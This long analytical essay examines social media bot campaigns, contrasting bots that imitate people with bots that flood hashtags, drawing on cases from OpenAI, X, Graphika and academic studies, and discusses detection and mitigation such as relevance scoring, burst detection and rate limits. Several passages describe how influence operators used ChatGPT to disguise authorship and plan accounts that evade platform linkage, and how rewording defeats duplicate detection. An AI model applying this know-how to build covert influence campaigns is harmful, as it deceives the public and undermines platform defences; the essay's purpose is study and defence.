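AI companies can find a campaign from its operators' prompts, which readers can't see, even if nothing about its posts looks odd. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators who wrote to ChatGPT in Russian and requested comments, mostly in English, for Facebook, LinkedIn, Substack, Telegram and X. They told it to hide any sign that the author was Russian.

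The comments promoted the International Burke Institute, which called itself an expert community based in Israel. Some came from accounts with the institute's name and logo, and others from supposedly ordinary users who did little except share its articles. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of other people's work, some under the wrong author's name. So the campaign imitated an institution as well as individuals.

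Its language still contained some clues. One article called Germany's former "traffic-light" coalition "the Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light. A Telegram channel that posed as an American news outlet promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes how some ChatGPT users planned to make Facebook accounts look human. OpenAI thinks they worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They had asked ChatGPT to edit their work reports. One report, about Facebook, recommended building everyday personas around lifestyle posts and professional interests, having the accounts interact, keeping backups, and separating the accounts' activity so that Facebook wouldn't connect them. OpenAI didn't say how many such accounts existed or whether they fooled anyone.

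The same users posed as Americans on X and complained that data centres were raising electricity bills. They asked ChatGPT for comic strips about an electricity auction and posted them with links to real news stories and hashtags such as #capacityauction.

### X's disclosure of August 2026

Almost three months later, on 27 August, X announced that it had found a farm of about 200,000 "suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts". It said 200 of them had posted in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate" about American AI and energy policy. These posts claimed that data centres were raising household bills and straining the grid, and some included AI-generated cartoons of data-centre operators getting rich. X said it had suspended the accounts that broke its rules.

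At least some of the 200 probably belonged to the campaign OpenAI had described. At least two of X's example images had already appeared in OpenAI's report, according to TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026). X's screenshots also showed #capacityauction.

*X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that Darren Linvill of Clemson searched for that hashtag in a collection of data from suspended accounts and found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Linvill said each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. That would make at least 118 posts, so some of them presumably didn't use the hashtag. The campaign X announced in August therefore seems to have lasted a few days in January.

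Linvill called the episode a "non-story" and said that no real people had seen the posts. His claim that nobody saw them is slightly too strong, because people can read a post without liking or answering it, and he had found fewer than a third of the 200 accounts. But an account that disappears after three posts has done little to imitate a person.

Many reports were more confident than the evidence allowed. The headline of TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* also says that the farm had posted to "thousands of followers", but the article notes that X gave no figures for engagement or reach. Nitzberg's (2026) Fox Business article, *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*, repeats the numbers and omits the word "suspected" from its headline.

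The disclosure describes the activity of only 200 of the 200,000 accounts. TechSpot suggested that the others might have criticised American tariffs and technology policy, because OpenAI's report mentioned such posts. But X chose the 200 for their subject, so their activity isn't evidence of what the rest were doing. The rest could have been posing as people, flooding Chinese searches as Nikita Bier had accused China of doing, or waiting to be sold. X's largest disclosure of the year therefore doesn't show whether imitation or flooding was more common.

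### How the platforms compare

The table includes the Zurich researchers' Reddit experiment, because it is the only case here in which the operators revealed everything themselves.

| Platform and case | Accounts | How they came to light | What looked human | What gave them away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, fox8 | 1,140 | Search for a ChatGPT phrase | Old accounts, selfies, varied activity | Leaked refusals, shared links |
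| X, Trump supporters | 400, later over 1,300 | Shared traits and posting patterns | Personas, varied wording, daytime hours | Batches, reused photos, contradictions |
| X, data centres | 200 | X didn't say | American personas, real news links | Prompts to ChatGPT, for at least some |
| Telegram, occupied Ukraine | 3,634 | Heavy or repeated commenting | Normal hours, local subjects | Odd names, nonsensical comments |
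| VKontakte | Thousands | Botnadzor | Ukrainian personas, debates | A copied photo, in one case |
| Bluesky | Hundreds | Bluesky and outside researchers | Real people's accounts | A post out of character, in one case |
| Facebook, LinkedIn and others, Burke Institute | Not published | Prompts to ChatGPT | Ordinary users, an "expert" institute | Russian prompts, copied articles |
| Reddit, Zurich experiment | 34 | The researchers' own disclosure | Invented biographies, tailored arguments | Unknown; Reddit removed 21 |

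How much disguise a bot uses seems to depend on what readers can see. A bot commenting on Telegram can manage with a meaningless username, while the plans for Facebook called for accounts that showed months of ordinary life. On Reddit, where people expect a proper argument, bots included invented biographical details in their comments.

Some operators still don't try to make their bots pass as people. EBU Spotlight's *Manufactured debate* found batches of identical comments aimed at the German news programmes Tagesschau and ZDFheute, most posted within a minute of each other. DFRLab's *How inauthentic accounts exploit Telegram comments to spread anti-Ukrainian narratives* (2024) had also found coordinated accounts in the comments on Telegram and Facebook.

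The table can't show which platform has the most imitating bots, because the evidence comes from different kinds of sources. Researchers could download millions of Telegram comments. Telegram itself has fewer duties to look for manipulation in the European Union because it reports fewer than 45 million monthly users there, according to Tech Policy Press' *What a growing Telegram disinformation network reveals about the DSA*. For YouTube, Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026) lists the removal of 2,254 channels linked to China and 867 linked to a Russian consulting firm. The bulletin describes what the channels posted about but not how they passed for genuine ones.

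### The bots that the Yandex strikes didn't silence

People also see bots where there is no good evidence of them. Between 7 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company best known for its search engine. Within a day of the third strike, users on X were claiming that Russian accounts had gone quiet among supporters of Donald Trump, the German party AfD and the British party Reform UK. Six posts making this claim received 6.3 million views in total.

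Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* traced the claim to a real chart from Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company. The chart showed automated traffic from Yandex's network falling to 0.4% of its recent peak. But most of that traffic comes from the program Yandex uses to index web pages for its search engine, and the chart didn't count social media accounts. Someone nevertheless put Reform UK's logo next to the chart and said the party's traffic had collapsed. That version was viewed 674,000 times.

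Graphika then checked the communities themselves. On Sunday 11 October, 1,022 accounts in its AfD group published 40,365 posts, down 4% from the 42,040 that 1,037 accounts had published a week earlier. Over the previous 11 weeks, the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38%. Graphika found no notable decline in the other groups either. The clearest declines were among Russian speakers, who had good reason to post less if their internet services had just failed.

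A Czech member of the European Parliament, Tomáš Zdechovský, had meanwhile shared a chart, with no platform or source given, in which AfD activity fell by 56%. He added that the fall would be telling if confirmed, but the French newspaper Le Parisien repeated the claim the next day and said in its headline that activity had collapsed.

Graphika's figures don't rule out Russian bots in these communities. A Russian operator can run bots without using Yandex's servers or any other computer in Russia. The bots that flooded Russian hashtags in 2011 logged in almost entirely from other countries. So the accounts could have kept posting through the strikes whether bots or Germans ran them.

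The figures may still help explain why people so readily believed the claim. The AfD accounts averaged about 40 posts each that Sunday, and anyone who comes across such an account may well suspect that it is a bot, especially if they already dislike what it posts.

### The bots nobody caught

The known cases are a poor sample of imitating bots, because each was found through some failure or leak. Yang and Menczer called fox8 "likely the tip of the iceberg", since other operators might be more careful. A simple filter for the phrase "as an AI language model" would have hidden all 1,140 accounts from their search.

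The leaked refusals allow a rough guess at how much of fox8 itself they missed. All 1,140 accounts had posted the phrase, but Yang and Menczer found only 1,205 refusals, so hardly any account had slipped twice. If slips happened at random, repeats would be this rare only if most of the operator's accounts had never slipped at all. Suppose the operator's accounts had an average of λ slips each. The average among accounts with at least one slip would be

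λ / (1 − e^(−λ))

Setting this equal to 1,205/1,140, or about 1.06, gives a λ of about 0.11. Only about 11% of accounts would have slipped, and the whole botnet would have had nearly 11,000 accounts. This estimate is very uncertain. Yang and Menczer collected no more than 200 recent tweets per account, so they may have missed some repeats. If the true average was 1.2, the estimated size of the botnet falls to about 3,600 accounts. The operator may also have fixed the problem on some accounts after the first slip.

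How researchers find bots affects what we think bots look like as well as how many we count. DFRLab looked for heavy commenting and repeated text, so a Telegram bot that wrote one original comment a day would not have been among its 3,634 accounts. The bots that survived longest on Telegram were mostly the more restrained ones. Readers who learn from these cases to look for mismatched photographs and strange usernames can spot the worst imitations but may miss better ones.

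Reports from AI companies have a different bias. OpenAI can catch a campaign with flawless posts, but only if its operators use OpenAI's models. Someone who runs a freely downloadable model on their own computer doesn't send prompts to any company.

These cases don't show how many successful imitations exist, and the Yandex episode shows the danger of guessing. Starting with accounts that researchers already know to be fake helps. The Zurich experiment provides one such sample, and Reddit apparently missed more than a third of its accounts. NATO StratCom COE's *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026) applies the same principle on a larger scale, testing whether platforms detect and remove fake engagement that the researchers arranged. But bought likes and comments are cheaper than a persona maintained for years, so even a platform that removes all of them could miss the best imitations.

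## What each kind of bot does to a discussion

Catching a bot doesn't show whether it had any effect. A measure that suits imitating bots can be useless for flooding bots. The false nurse in Corvell has almost certainly failed if she gets no likes, replies or followers, but an account that fills #CorvellMarch with holiday photographs normally gets none, and the flood may still have worked as intended.

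### Different signs of success

An imitating bot needs a response from real people, so likes, replies and reposts are a reasonable first test of whether it works. Only responses from real people count, which rules out the Syrian botnet's retweets of its own tweets. But the operator usually wants to change what people think, or what they believe other people think, and a response is only a step towards that. To measure such a change, a researcher has to ask people, preferably with a comparison group that never saw the bots. The deltas on Reddit were a rough substitute for asking them.

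A flood has to be judged by what happened to everybody else's posts: how far they sank, how long readers had to search for them and how many readers gave up. Suppose a share p of the search results is genuine and the genuine posts are mixed in at random. The chance that a reader who looks at n posts finds nothing genuine is

(1 − p)ⁿ

and finding k genuine posts takes, on average, k/p posts of reading.

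| Genuine share of results | Chance that 15 posts include nothing genuine | Posts to read to find five genuine ones |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.003% | 10 |
| 10% | 21% | 50 |
| 5% | 46% | 100 |
| 1.6% | 79% | about 310 |

Bots that halve the share of genuine posts under a hashtag are a nuisance. But if they cut that share to 5%, nearly half of the people who read 15 posts will see no genuine ones, and many of them may conclude that nothing is happening.

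How many people give up searching a flooded hashtag depends on their patience, and the platform is best placed to measure this. It could check its records for searches that ended without a click, people who tried several search terms in a row, and people who stopped returning to a hashtag. For the Russian flood of 2011, Thomas and colleagues counted the tweets that searches returned but did not track what the searchers did next.

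### Roberts's account of flooding as censorship

The political scientist Margaret Roberts gave the best-known explanation of why a flood can work as censorship even though nobody deletes anything. Her doctoral dissertation about China, *Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (2014), distinguishes three ways to control information. Fear relies on the threat of punishment. Friction makes information slower, more expensive or more awkward to get. Flooding makes competing information so plentiful and easy to get that people consume it instead. With friction and flooding, determined people can still find the unwelcome information, but fewer people do. A summary of Roberts's later book, *Censored*, compares this kind of censorship to a tax on information rather than a ban.

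Roberts opens with an example of friction. In 2010 Google stopped filtering its search results in China, and the government responded by slowing its services, so that only about a quarter of attempts to reach Gmail succeeded. Google's research found that even a 400-millisecond delay reduced the number of searches by 0.44%. Google's share of the Chinese search market fell from almost a quarter in 2010 to 3% in 2013, though competition from Baidu must explain part of that.

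Most of the young Gmail users Roberts interviewed that summer had switched to Chinese services, and many didn't know that the government had caused the delays. The minority who did know kept using Google in protest. Roberts concluded that small inconveniences work best when people don't realize that someone imposed them. In an interview for The Monkey Cage's *China is weaponizing online distraction* (2018), she described friction and flooding as ways to "reroute users" without making the censorship obvious.

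According to New Books Network's summary of the book, the extra effort is meant to deter most people, who are busy and not very interested in politics, while highly motivated people get through. In Corvell, the march's organisers would find each other however much junk was under the hashtag, but a resident with five minutes to spare before work might not find them.

Governments have reasons to prefer this to threats. Roberts points out in Asia Experts Forum's *Molly Roberts on Censored* that threats only work if people know what they aren't supposed to say, which is hard to teach a whole population of internet users. Threats also provoke resentment, and a government that frightens everyone into silence stops hearing their grievances.

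Flooding and imitation can serve the same government in different ways. *Why Botter* (Stukal, Sanovich and colleagues, 2022), a study of Russian bots, starts from a citizen deciding whether to support the opposition. Irrelevant posts make it harder for that citizen to stay informed. Fake supporters of the government make the opposition look weak, so joining it seems less worthwhile. A survey of people's opinions of the government might detect the influence of the fake supporters but miss that of the irrelevant posts.

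### Objections to Roberts's account

A flood of stray commas is easy to notice. Mexican users spotted the spam under #YaMeCanse, nicknamed the accounts and moved to new hashtags. Roberts's own research suggests that obvious censorship can backfire. An experiment in her dissertation showed blog readers an error page in place of a removed post and measured whether they then clicked on another post about the same subject. According to UCI Law's *Fear or Friction?*, knowing about censorship didn't stop people from spreading information and often made them look for more.

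But even readers who notice a flood have to scroll past it, and noticing it could make them more or less willing to make that effort. Some people will search harder out of anger. Others will blame the platform and close the page, especially if the rubbish looks like ordinary advertising.

Roberts concedes that people make more effort to find information in a crisis. On 29 September 2014, China blocked Instagram to contain posts about protests in Hong Kong, and VPN downloads rose. Stanford REAP's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts* reports that many of the new users wanted their entertainment back, but soon moved on from pictures of pop stars to banned political websites. Roberts calls this the "Achilles heel" of friction. Floods have the same weakness, because operators tend to aim them at protests and disputed elections, when people most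 want to know what is happening.

Under the theory, a street protest is also a difficult target for flooding. Roberts argues that friction and flooding are easiest when one group controls the information, as when a company learns of a fault in its own product, and harder when competing groups want to release it. Thousands of people with phones can report a march, so a flood is unlikely to keep it secret for long. It might still delay the news by a few hours, which could be all the operator needs.

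The evidence for flooding is also weaker than the evidence for friction. To test flooding, the dissertation compared how closely many Chinese newspapers coordinated their propaganda on each topic with the number of Google results on that topic. The number of results measures how far the propaganda spread, but it doesn't show that readers failed to find something else. Newspapers repeating an official story also differ greatly from bots posting football scores under a protest hashtag.

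Finally, calling a flood censorship suggests that someone meant to censor, which may not be true. The escort advertisements of November 2022 made news of the Chinese protests just as hard to find whether the government or an escort business had paid for them. Roberts's theory explains what a flood does to readers much better than why a particular flood happened.

### A simulation of infiltration, deception and flooding

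Flooding real discussions as an experiment would harm them, so some researchers simulate the floods. *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics* (Truong, Lou and colleagues, 2024) uses a model called SimSoM to compare several tactics on one network. The network contains 10,006 real Twitter accounts from June 2017, each following about 180 others, plus about 500 fake accounts, or 5% of the number of real ones.

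Every simulated user has a feed of the 15 latest messages from the accounts they follow. At each step, a user either posts something new or reshares a message from the feed, with equal probability. The chance of choosing a particular message to reshare is

a × e × r / (the sum of a × e × r for all messages in the feed)

where a is the message's appeal, e is the number of times that accounts the user follows have shared it, and r is its recency, which falls as the message gets older.

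Each message also has a quality between 0 and 1, which represents traits such as accuracy and originality and doesn't directly affect whether people share it. Real users' messages mostly have high quality (about 0.9 on average, from the formula in the paper) and low appeal (about 0.17). Messages from fake accounts always have a quality of 0. Truong and colleagues ran the simulation until it settled, averaged the quality of the messages in real users' feeds, and divided the result by the average in a network without fake accounts.

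They then varied three tactics. Infiltration is the probability that a real user follows any given fake account. Deception is the probability that a fake account's message has the maximum appeal of 1. Flooding is the number of times a fake account shares each message, up to 64.

| Infiltration | Flooding | Deception | Quality compared with no fake accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | None | Less than half |
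| 1% | 64 times | None | Below 70% |
| 1% | None | Every message | About 70% |
| 1% | 64 times | Every message | Below 70% |
| 10% | 64 times | None | 40% |
| 10% | None | Every message | 40% |
| 10% | 64 times | Every message | 30% |

Truong and colleagues concluded that infiltration does the most harm. Bots that pass as people are well suited to infiltration because a convincing persona is meant to persuade people to follow the account.

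The size of the gap depends partly on the settings, though. With about 500 fake accounts, an infiltration rate of 10% means that a typical user follows 50 of them alongside 180 real accounts, so more than a fifth of the accounts the user follows are fake. In the runs that tested flooding and deception alone, the same user followed only about five fake accounts, so it isn't surprising that those runs showed less damage, even if the five were very noisy.

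### Why the model's flooding is a different thing

"Flooding" in SimSoM has little in common with filling a hashtag with junk. The model leaves out search, as Truong and colleagues acknowledge, so a fake account can reach only people who follow it or who follow somebody who reshares its posts. Most of the accounts that used #GenocideGames had no followers, so they would have had no effect in the model.

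The feed in the model also lists each message only once, so sharing one message 64 times makes it look popular but doesn't seem to take up 64 places. Suppose a feed contains 14 ordinary messages and one that a fake account has shared 64 times, all equally appealing and recent. A user who reshares something will choose the fake account's message 64 times out of 78, or 82% of the time. This kind of false popularity is usually associated with bots that imitate people. On a flooded hashtag, by contrast, the 14 ordinary messages don't appear on the page.

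The model's definition of quality also leaves out relevance. The tram timetable that hid the march in Corvell was accurate, so a smoke screen of such posts might hardly lower the average quality. The model supports the claim that bots with real followers do more damage in people's feeds than bots that post a lot, but it can't be used to judge whether a hashtag flood does more or less damage than either.

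Truong and colleagues used a simulation, so they could count the users who had a message in their feed as well as those who reshared it. Reshares underestimated exposure by a factor of about ten. When reshares of a fake account's message rose tenfold, the number of users exposed to it rose about sixfold, compared with less than fourfold for messages from real users. So even an imitating bot may have reached more people than one would estimate from its reshares.

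Truong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that fake accounts lowered the average quality less when they concentrated on influential users than when they attracted followers at random. The low-quality posts collected in a few feeds and left the others fairly clean. But an operator may care much more about a few people than about the average. *Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems* (2018), a study of the Catalan independence referendum of October 2017, found that bots targeted influential people on both sides and bombarded supporters of independence with violent content. An average for the whole network could hide most of the effect on these groups.

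### What happened to the users of #YaMeCanse

Suárez-Serrato and colleagues planned to test whether the number of bot tweets predicted the moves from one numbered #YaMeCanse hashtag to the next, but their preliminary study doesn't include that analysis. Its abstract suggests that bots "played a critical role in disrupting online communication", but the results show only that bots were present.

The study does contain a hint of disruption in the dates when each hashtag was busiest:

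| Hashtag | Period of strongest use in 2014 |
|---|---|
| #YaMeCanse | 7 November–14 December |
| #YaMeCanse2 | 1–16 December |
| #YaMeCanse3 | 8–16 December |
| #YaMeCanse4 | 9–16 December |

From 9 to 14 December, all four hashtags were busy at once. If people were posting under all of them, anyone who wanted to follow the protest had to check all four, which is a cost in Roberts's sense even if each was readable. But the counts include spam, so the older hashtags may have stayed busy partly because bots kept posting there after people had left.

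The sample sizes don't show whether the discussion lost users, because the activists who collected the tweets recorded each hashtag for a different, limited period. The samples fall from 14,756 accounts for the first hashtag to 437 for the fifth, but not steadily, since the second has 1,605 accounts and the third has 8,831.

The best evidence of resilience is that people kept moving to new numbered hashtags. Motherboard's *The Protest Mexico’s Pro-Government Twitter Bots Couldn’t Silence* reports that they did the same with #EnDefensaDeAristegui, a hashtag supporting a journalist who had lost her radio show. But these were probably the committed users. Suárez-Serrato and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that protests also depend on many loosely involved people who pass the message on. Those people have the least reason to search for the right hashtag, so a study of a flood's effects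 should look for them first.

### Russian bots on days of opposition activity

Stukal and colleagues had much better data, but it covered the behaviour of bots rather than readers. They collected about 32 million Russian-language tweets about politics from 2015 to 2018 and identified 1,516 accounts they were confident were pro-government bots. They looked at how the bots behaved on days with street protests of at least 1,000 people, and on 24 days when 15 opposition and independent accounts tweeted at least five times as much as usual. Only two of those 24 days coincided with a street protest.

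Each bot posted about one extra tweet on days of high online opposition activity, and about a quarter of a tweet extra on days of street protest. The bots also retweeted a wider range of accounts on both kinds of day. Stukal and colleagues treat this as a sign of flooding in Roberts's sense, since a mixture of other news could distract people from the protest. Each bot posted about half a tweet more than usual about Vladimir Putin when the opposition was active online, but the bots tweeted about him less than usual during street protests. Stukal and colleagues concluded that the bots served more to control what people talked about online than to keep them off the streets.

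The evidence that the bots were flooding is indirect. A bot that retweets more will usually retweet more accounts, so some of the extra variety in sources may result from the extra volume. A wider range of sources also doesn't necessarily mean a wider range of subjects, because 20 pro-government accounts can all attack the same protest.

Together, the bots produced about 1,500 extra tweets on a day of high opposition activity, or roughly one a minute. The whole collection averaged about 22,000 tweets a day, so this was an increase of perhaps 7%, spread over all of Russian politics, and it would not have made the opposition hard to find. The 1,500 figure is a lower bound, however. Stukal and colleagues cite an estimate of around 30,000 pro-government bots between 2014 and 2018. If all of them had been active at once and had reacted the same way, they would have added about 21 tweets a minute,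 enough to swamp a small hashtag but not the whole discussion.

The bots' modest reaction is therefore much better evidence of what their operators intended than of any effect. Sanovich, Stukal and Tucker (2018), in *Turning the Virtual Tables*, classify governments' responses to online opposition as offline action, technical restrictions on access, and online engagement, and place bots under engagement. A successful flood would fit under both engagement and restrictions on access, because it consists of posts but restricts access. Showing that a flood had restricted access would require measuring access.

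### Studies of activists who met bots

Two later studies examine how bots affect activists. *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (2024) found that bots made activists more negative but didn't make them take part less. *Social bots weaken activist cohesion* (2026) found that bots damaged the ties between activists. These results are compatible, since people can post as much as before while becoming gloomier and less united. A study that only counted posts would miss these changes.

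Sentiment, engagement and cohesion describe people who are already in the discussion. They are good measures of what a hostile or divisive bot that passes as a person might do. But the people a flood affects most are the hardest to find in this kind of data, because they never posted anything. Someone who searches for a protest for the first time, finds page after page of junk and leaves has no earlier posts to compare and no ties to weaken.

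### Effort and impact in the 2022 midterms

The size of a campaign that imitates real people is a poor measure of its influence. As DiResta puts it, "Evidence of *effort* is not evidence of *impact*." Her example is six networks of fake accounts that Twitter disclosed on 26 October 2022. The accounts had commented on that year's US midterm elections, and Twitter's technical evidence linked three networks to China and three to Iran.

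Of the 705,864 tweets the networks had sent, 592,333 (84%) had no likes. DiResta, Cryst and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms* that the networks had attracted little engagement and that real Americans still dominated the conversations the networks tried to join. More broadly, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) write in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* that people often mistakenly believe average exposure to problematic content is high.

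The 84% figure helps counter alarming headlines, but it may mislead if the total includes retweets. A like on a retweet normally goes to the original tweet, so many retweets would show no likes however much readers enjoyed them. One network posing as American conservatives sent 255,604 tweets, more than a third of the total, and one of its accounts made over 300 retweets a day.

The networks behind this total also differed greatly. One with only 16 accounts sent 24,579 tweets, or 3.5% of the total, and received 1,359,772 likes, about 55 per tweet. Most of its accounts posed as left-leaning Americans. Its most successful persona, "Alicia Smith", had 24,319 followers, and several dozen of her tweets drew more than 5,000 reactions each. It's not clear how much of the posting was automated, so some of these accounts may have been run by people using false names instead of by bots.

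An account that gets few likes can still sometimes reach politicians and journalists. 10Votes81, which posed as a progressive campaign group, had 2,244 followers, and its most popular tweet drew 612 reactions. But several of the politicians and groups it supported thanked it in replies, including the Senate candidate John Fetterman. A candidate for county commissioner in Texas shared its endorsement on Facebook, and a Washington television station quoted one of its tweets. These successes were small, and the politicians' replies were mostly routine, but they show that people in politics took the group for a real one, which could not be seen from the number of likes.

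### If the aim had been to flood

If the operators had instead wanted to bury a discussion, the 592,333 tweets without likes would not show whether they had failed. Many likes might even be a bad sign for the operators, if it meant that people were reading and arguing with the posts.

The tweets' effect would have depended on when and where they appeared. If all 592,333 had appeared under one hashtag in two days, they would have arrived at about 206 a minute. With 10 genuine tweets a minute, fewer than 5% of the posts would have been genuine, and about half of the readers who looked at 15 posts in a newest-first view would have found no genuine ones. If the same tweets had been spread over months and many subjects, they would not have kept anyone from finding genuine posts.

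The real networks were much closer to the second case. The conservative network was most active from March to September 2022, and even if it sent all its tweets in those seven months, it averaged less than one a minute across everything it discussed. The Russian bots of 2011 sent fewer tweets in total than the midterm networks, but concentrated them on 20 hashtags in two days. So the midterm networks probably failed as a flood too, judging by their slow pace and scattered subjects rather than the missing likes.

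## Finding and stopping floods

A platform can move holiday photographs out of the way under #CorvellMarch without finding out whether a person or a program posted them. It can judge all the posts under a hashtag together, by their topics, how fast they arrive and how similar they are. Useful bots pass this kind of check. The ones that spread the human rights report under #Tanhuato looked automated, but their posts were on topic.

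### Scoring posts for relevance

To score relevance, software needs examples of what people normally discuss under the hashtag. It could take 2,000 posts from before a surge, from as many different accounts as possible, and add news reports about the march. A language model then converts each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. If a is the embedding of a new post and b is the average of the examples, the post's relevance is

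(a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have nothing in common. A post about police closing a bridge on the route might score 0.7, and one about a sunset might score 0.1. To choose a cut-off, people would label a few hundred posts by hand and check how many genuine ones each cut-off would hide.

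If the examples are about Corvell in general, the tram timetable will score well and the smoke screen will work. If spam has filled the hashtag from the start, the examples will contain spam too. Real news can also score low at first, because a post about tear gas won't resemble anything in a sample collected on a peaceful morning. It's therefore safer to move low-scoring posts further down than to delete them.

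Relevance alone can't stop a flood of slogans. An account that repeats "Close the hospital" every thirty seconds is perfectly on topic.

### Spotting bursts and near-duplicates

A sudden rise in volume shows when to look more closely. If a hashtag normally gets λ posts a minute and n arrive in the latest minute, a simple measure of surprise is

z = (n − λ) / √λ

Random variation rarely takes z above 3. If a hashtag normally gets 10 posts a minute, a flood that raises the total to 102 gives a z of about 29. But z also reaches about 16 if police charge the march and real people post 60 times in a minute. A burst is therefore a reason to inspect the posts, but it doesn't prove that bots wrote them. A steady flood, such as the roughly one post a minute that #GenocideGames received for three months, may not produce a burst at all.

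The inspection can look for posts that are nearly the same. One method splits each post into pairs of neighbouring words and compares the two sets of pairs:

similarity = pairs in both posts / pairs in either post

"Beautiful sunset over the beach today" and "Beautiful sunset over the harbour today" share three of their seven distinct pairs of neighbouring words, so their similarity is 0.43. The software links posts into a cluster when their similarity is above a chosen threshold, and can also link posts that share a picture or web address. Checking each of 100,000 posts against every other would take about 5 billion comparisons, so large systems use shortcuts to pick out likely matches first.

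Rewording a post defeats this method. "What a lovely evening by the sea" shares no word pairs with either sunset post, though its embedding would be close to theirs. The posts of random dictionary words used to fake trends in Turkey don't resemble each other either, but they would score low on relevance. The hardest flood to catch would be varied, plausible posts about the march, which a language model can now write cheaply.

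### Limiting how much of the page one group can fill

Once the software has grouped the posts, it can limit how many places on a page each account or cluster takes. Suppose a page shows 15 posts, with at most one from any account and two from any cluster. The seven accounts that flooded #Syria in 2011 could have taken at most seven places, however fast they posted, leaving at least eight for other people's posts.

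The limit per account would have done nothing against the Russian bots, because thousands of them took part. The limit per cluster helps only if the software recognises their posts as alike. If a flood falls into k clusters, each cluster can take c places and the page has N places, the number left for everyone else is at least

N − k × c

Four clusters would leave seven of the 15 places free, but an operator who varies the wording enough to produce eight clusters could still fill the page.

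Real people also post near-duplicates. If 500 marchers copy the same warning about police at the north gate, the limit hides 498 copies, but readers still see the warning. Suspending the marchers would be a much greater loss. The method also applies regardless of why people are posting. In 2020, it would have protected the racist hashtag #whitelivesmatter by pushing down the videos of Korean singers that people posted to disrupt it.

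### Where ranked views fail

Ranking already gives most people who search some protection. It roughly halved the number of bot tweets in the Russian search results of 2011. But ranking can choose only from the posts that the software collects, and X's software starts with about 500 candidates. If it had drawn them from the newest posts on #Triumfalnaya at the reported peak, when perhaps 1.6% were genuine, only eight would have been genuine, however the software ranked them.

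Ranking can also bury new eyewitness accounts. A newly posted photograph of police entering the hospital in Corvell has no likes yet. Under X's formula, if the scores share a scale and the posts are otherwise equal, a post with three likes ranks above the photograph unless the photograph's relevance score is about 97 points higher.

Operators can also buy likes. A platform could reduce both problems by reserving a few places for relevant posts that are less than ten minutes old and don't belong to a large cluster, whether or not anyone has liked them.

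### Rate limits against few accounts and many

X now limits unverified accounts to 50 original posts and 200 replies a day, and divides the daily total into smaller half-hourly limits. According to heise online's *X*, an archived help page shows that all users could post 2,400 times a day as late as 5 May 2026. Engadget's *X accounts are limited to 50 posts and 200 replies a day* notes that the same help page still mentions the old figure.

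The table applies the new limit to three earlier floods. The costs are based on a price of 1.3 euro cents per X account, the average that NATO StratCom COE found in 2025.

| Flood | Accounts used | Posts per account per day | Accounts needed at 50 posts a day | Cost of those accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #Syria, April 2011 | 7 | about 620 | 87 | €1.13 |
| Syrian botnet, week 28 | 64 | about 820 | 1,050 | €13.65 |
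| Russian bots, December 2011 | 25,860 | 8.5 | 4,408 | €57 |

The old limit would not have stopped any of these floods. Under the new one, the Syrian operators would have needed many more accounts, but these would have cost very little. The Russian bots would not have been affected, because their operators used nearly six times as many accounts as they would need today. Replies can also carry hashtags, so an account using its full allowance could post 250 times a day, and 18 such accounts could repeat the first flood.

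A half-hourly limit looks more useful against bursts. If all the bots took part at the Russian peak, each had to tweet about twice every half-hour. But a limit of one post per half-hour would also stop a witness from posting a second photograph. Even 50 posts a day may be too few for somebody reporting live from a march. The daily limit doesn't apply to people who pay for verification, including bot operators.

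Bluesky's limits are much looser. The ones it announced in 2023 let an account create 1,666 posts or other records an hour, or about 28 a minute. If a hashtag drew 10 genuine posts a minute, an account posting at that rate could fill nearly three-quarters of a newest-first view for an hour. Limiting each account to one place in the view would reduce its share to one post in 15.

### Limits on hashtags and rules against misusing them

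Threads, Meta's rival to X, allows one topic tag per post. If an app submits a post with several in the text, Threads uses the first valid one, according to Meta's *Threads Posts*. Social Media Today explains that this limit makes it harder for spammers to add every popular tag to a post and appear in as many searches as possible. Instagram allows five hashtags, and Social Media Today quotes the company as saying that a few targeted tags work better than many generic ones.

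Putting 92 posts a minute under each of 20 hashtags takes 1,840 posts a minute with one tag each, but only 368 with five. A limit of one tag per post does nothing against a flood of a single hashtag, and it makes it harder for people to escape such a flood. Protesters moving from #YaMeCanse to #YaMeCanse2 might want to use both tags for a while so that latecomers can find them, and under the limit they would have to post everything twice.

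X relies more on written rules. Its *Authenticity* (2025) prohibits bulk, duplicate or irrelevant posts that disrupt people's experience, "excessive, unrelated hashtags", and repeatedly posting and deleting the same content. X may leave such posts out of search results and trends or suspend the accounts. Its *Developer Agreement* allows automated accounts to post scheduled news and earthquake alerts, but treats identical posts from several accounts as spam.

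One of X's hashtag rules depends on an "intent to subvert or manipulate a conversation", but most of the others don't mention intent. X could therefore have acted against the Chinese spam without deciding whether an advertiser or a government was behind it. The rules date from April 2025, and users were still complaining about the spam in 2026, so the problem was enforcement.

### Human review of trends

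Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, relies more on human moderators. By default, its software keeps a new hashtag off a server's trending list until a moderator approves it. This review would catch many faked trends, such as the gambling slogans in Turkey. However, it protects only the list, so anyone who opens the hashtag still sees the junk under it.

Approval also takes time. A moderator who knows the language has to be available to decide whether a sudden topic is real, while people who need the news wait. Software could counter the Turkish method with less work by recounting the posts just before it lists a trend and ignoring any that their authors have deleted. Operators would then have to leave the posts up for longer, giving users and spam filters more chance to notice them.

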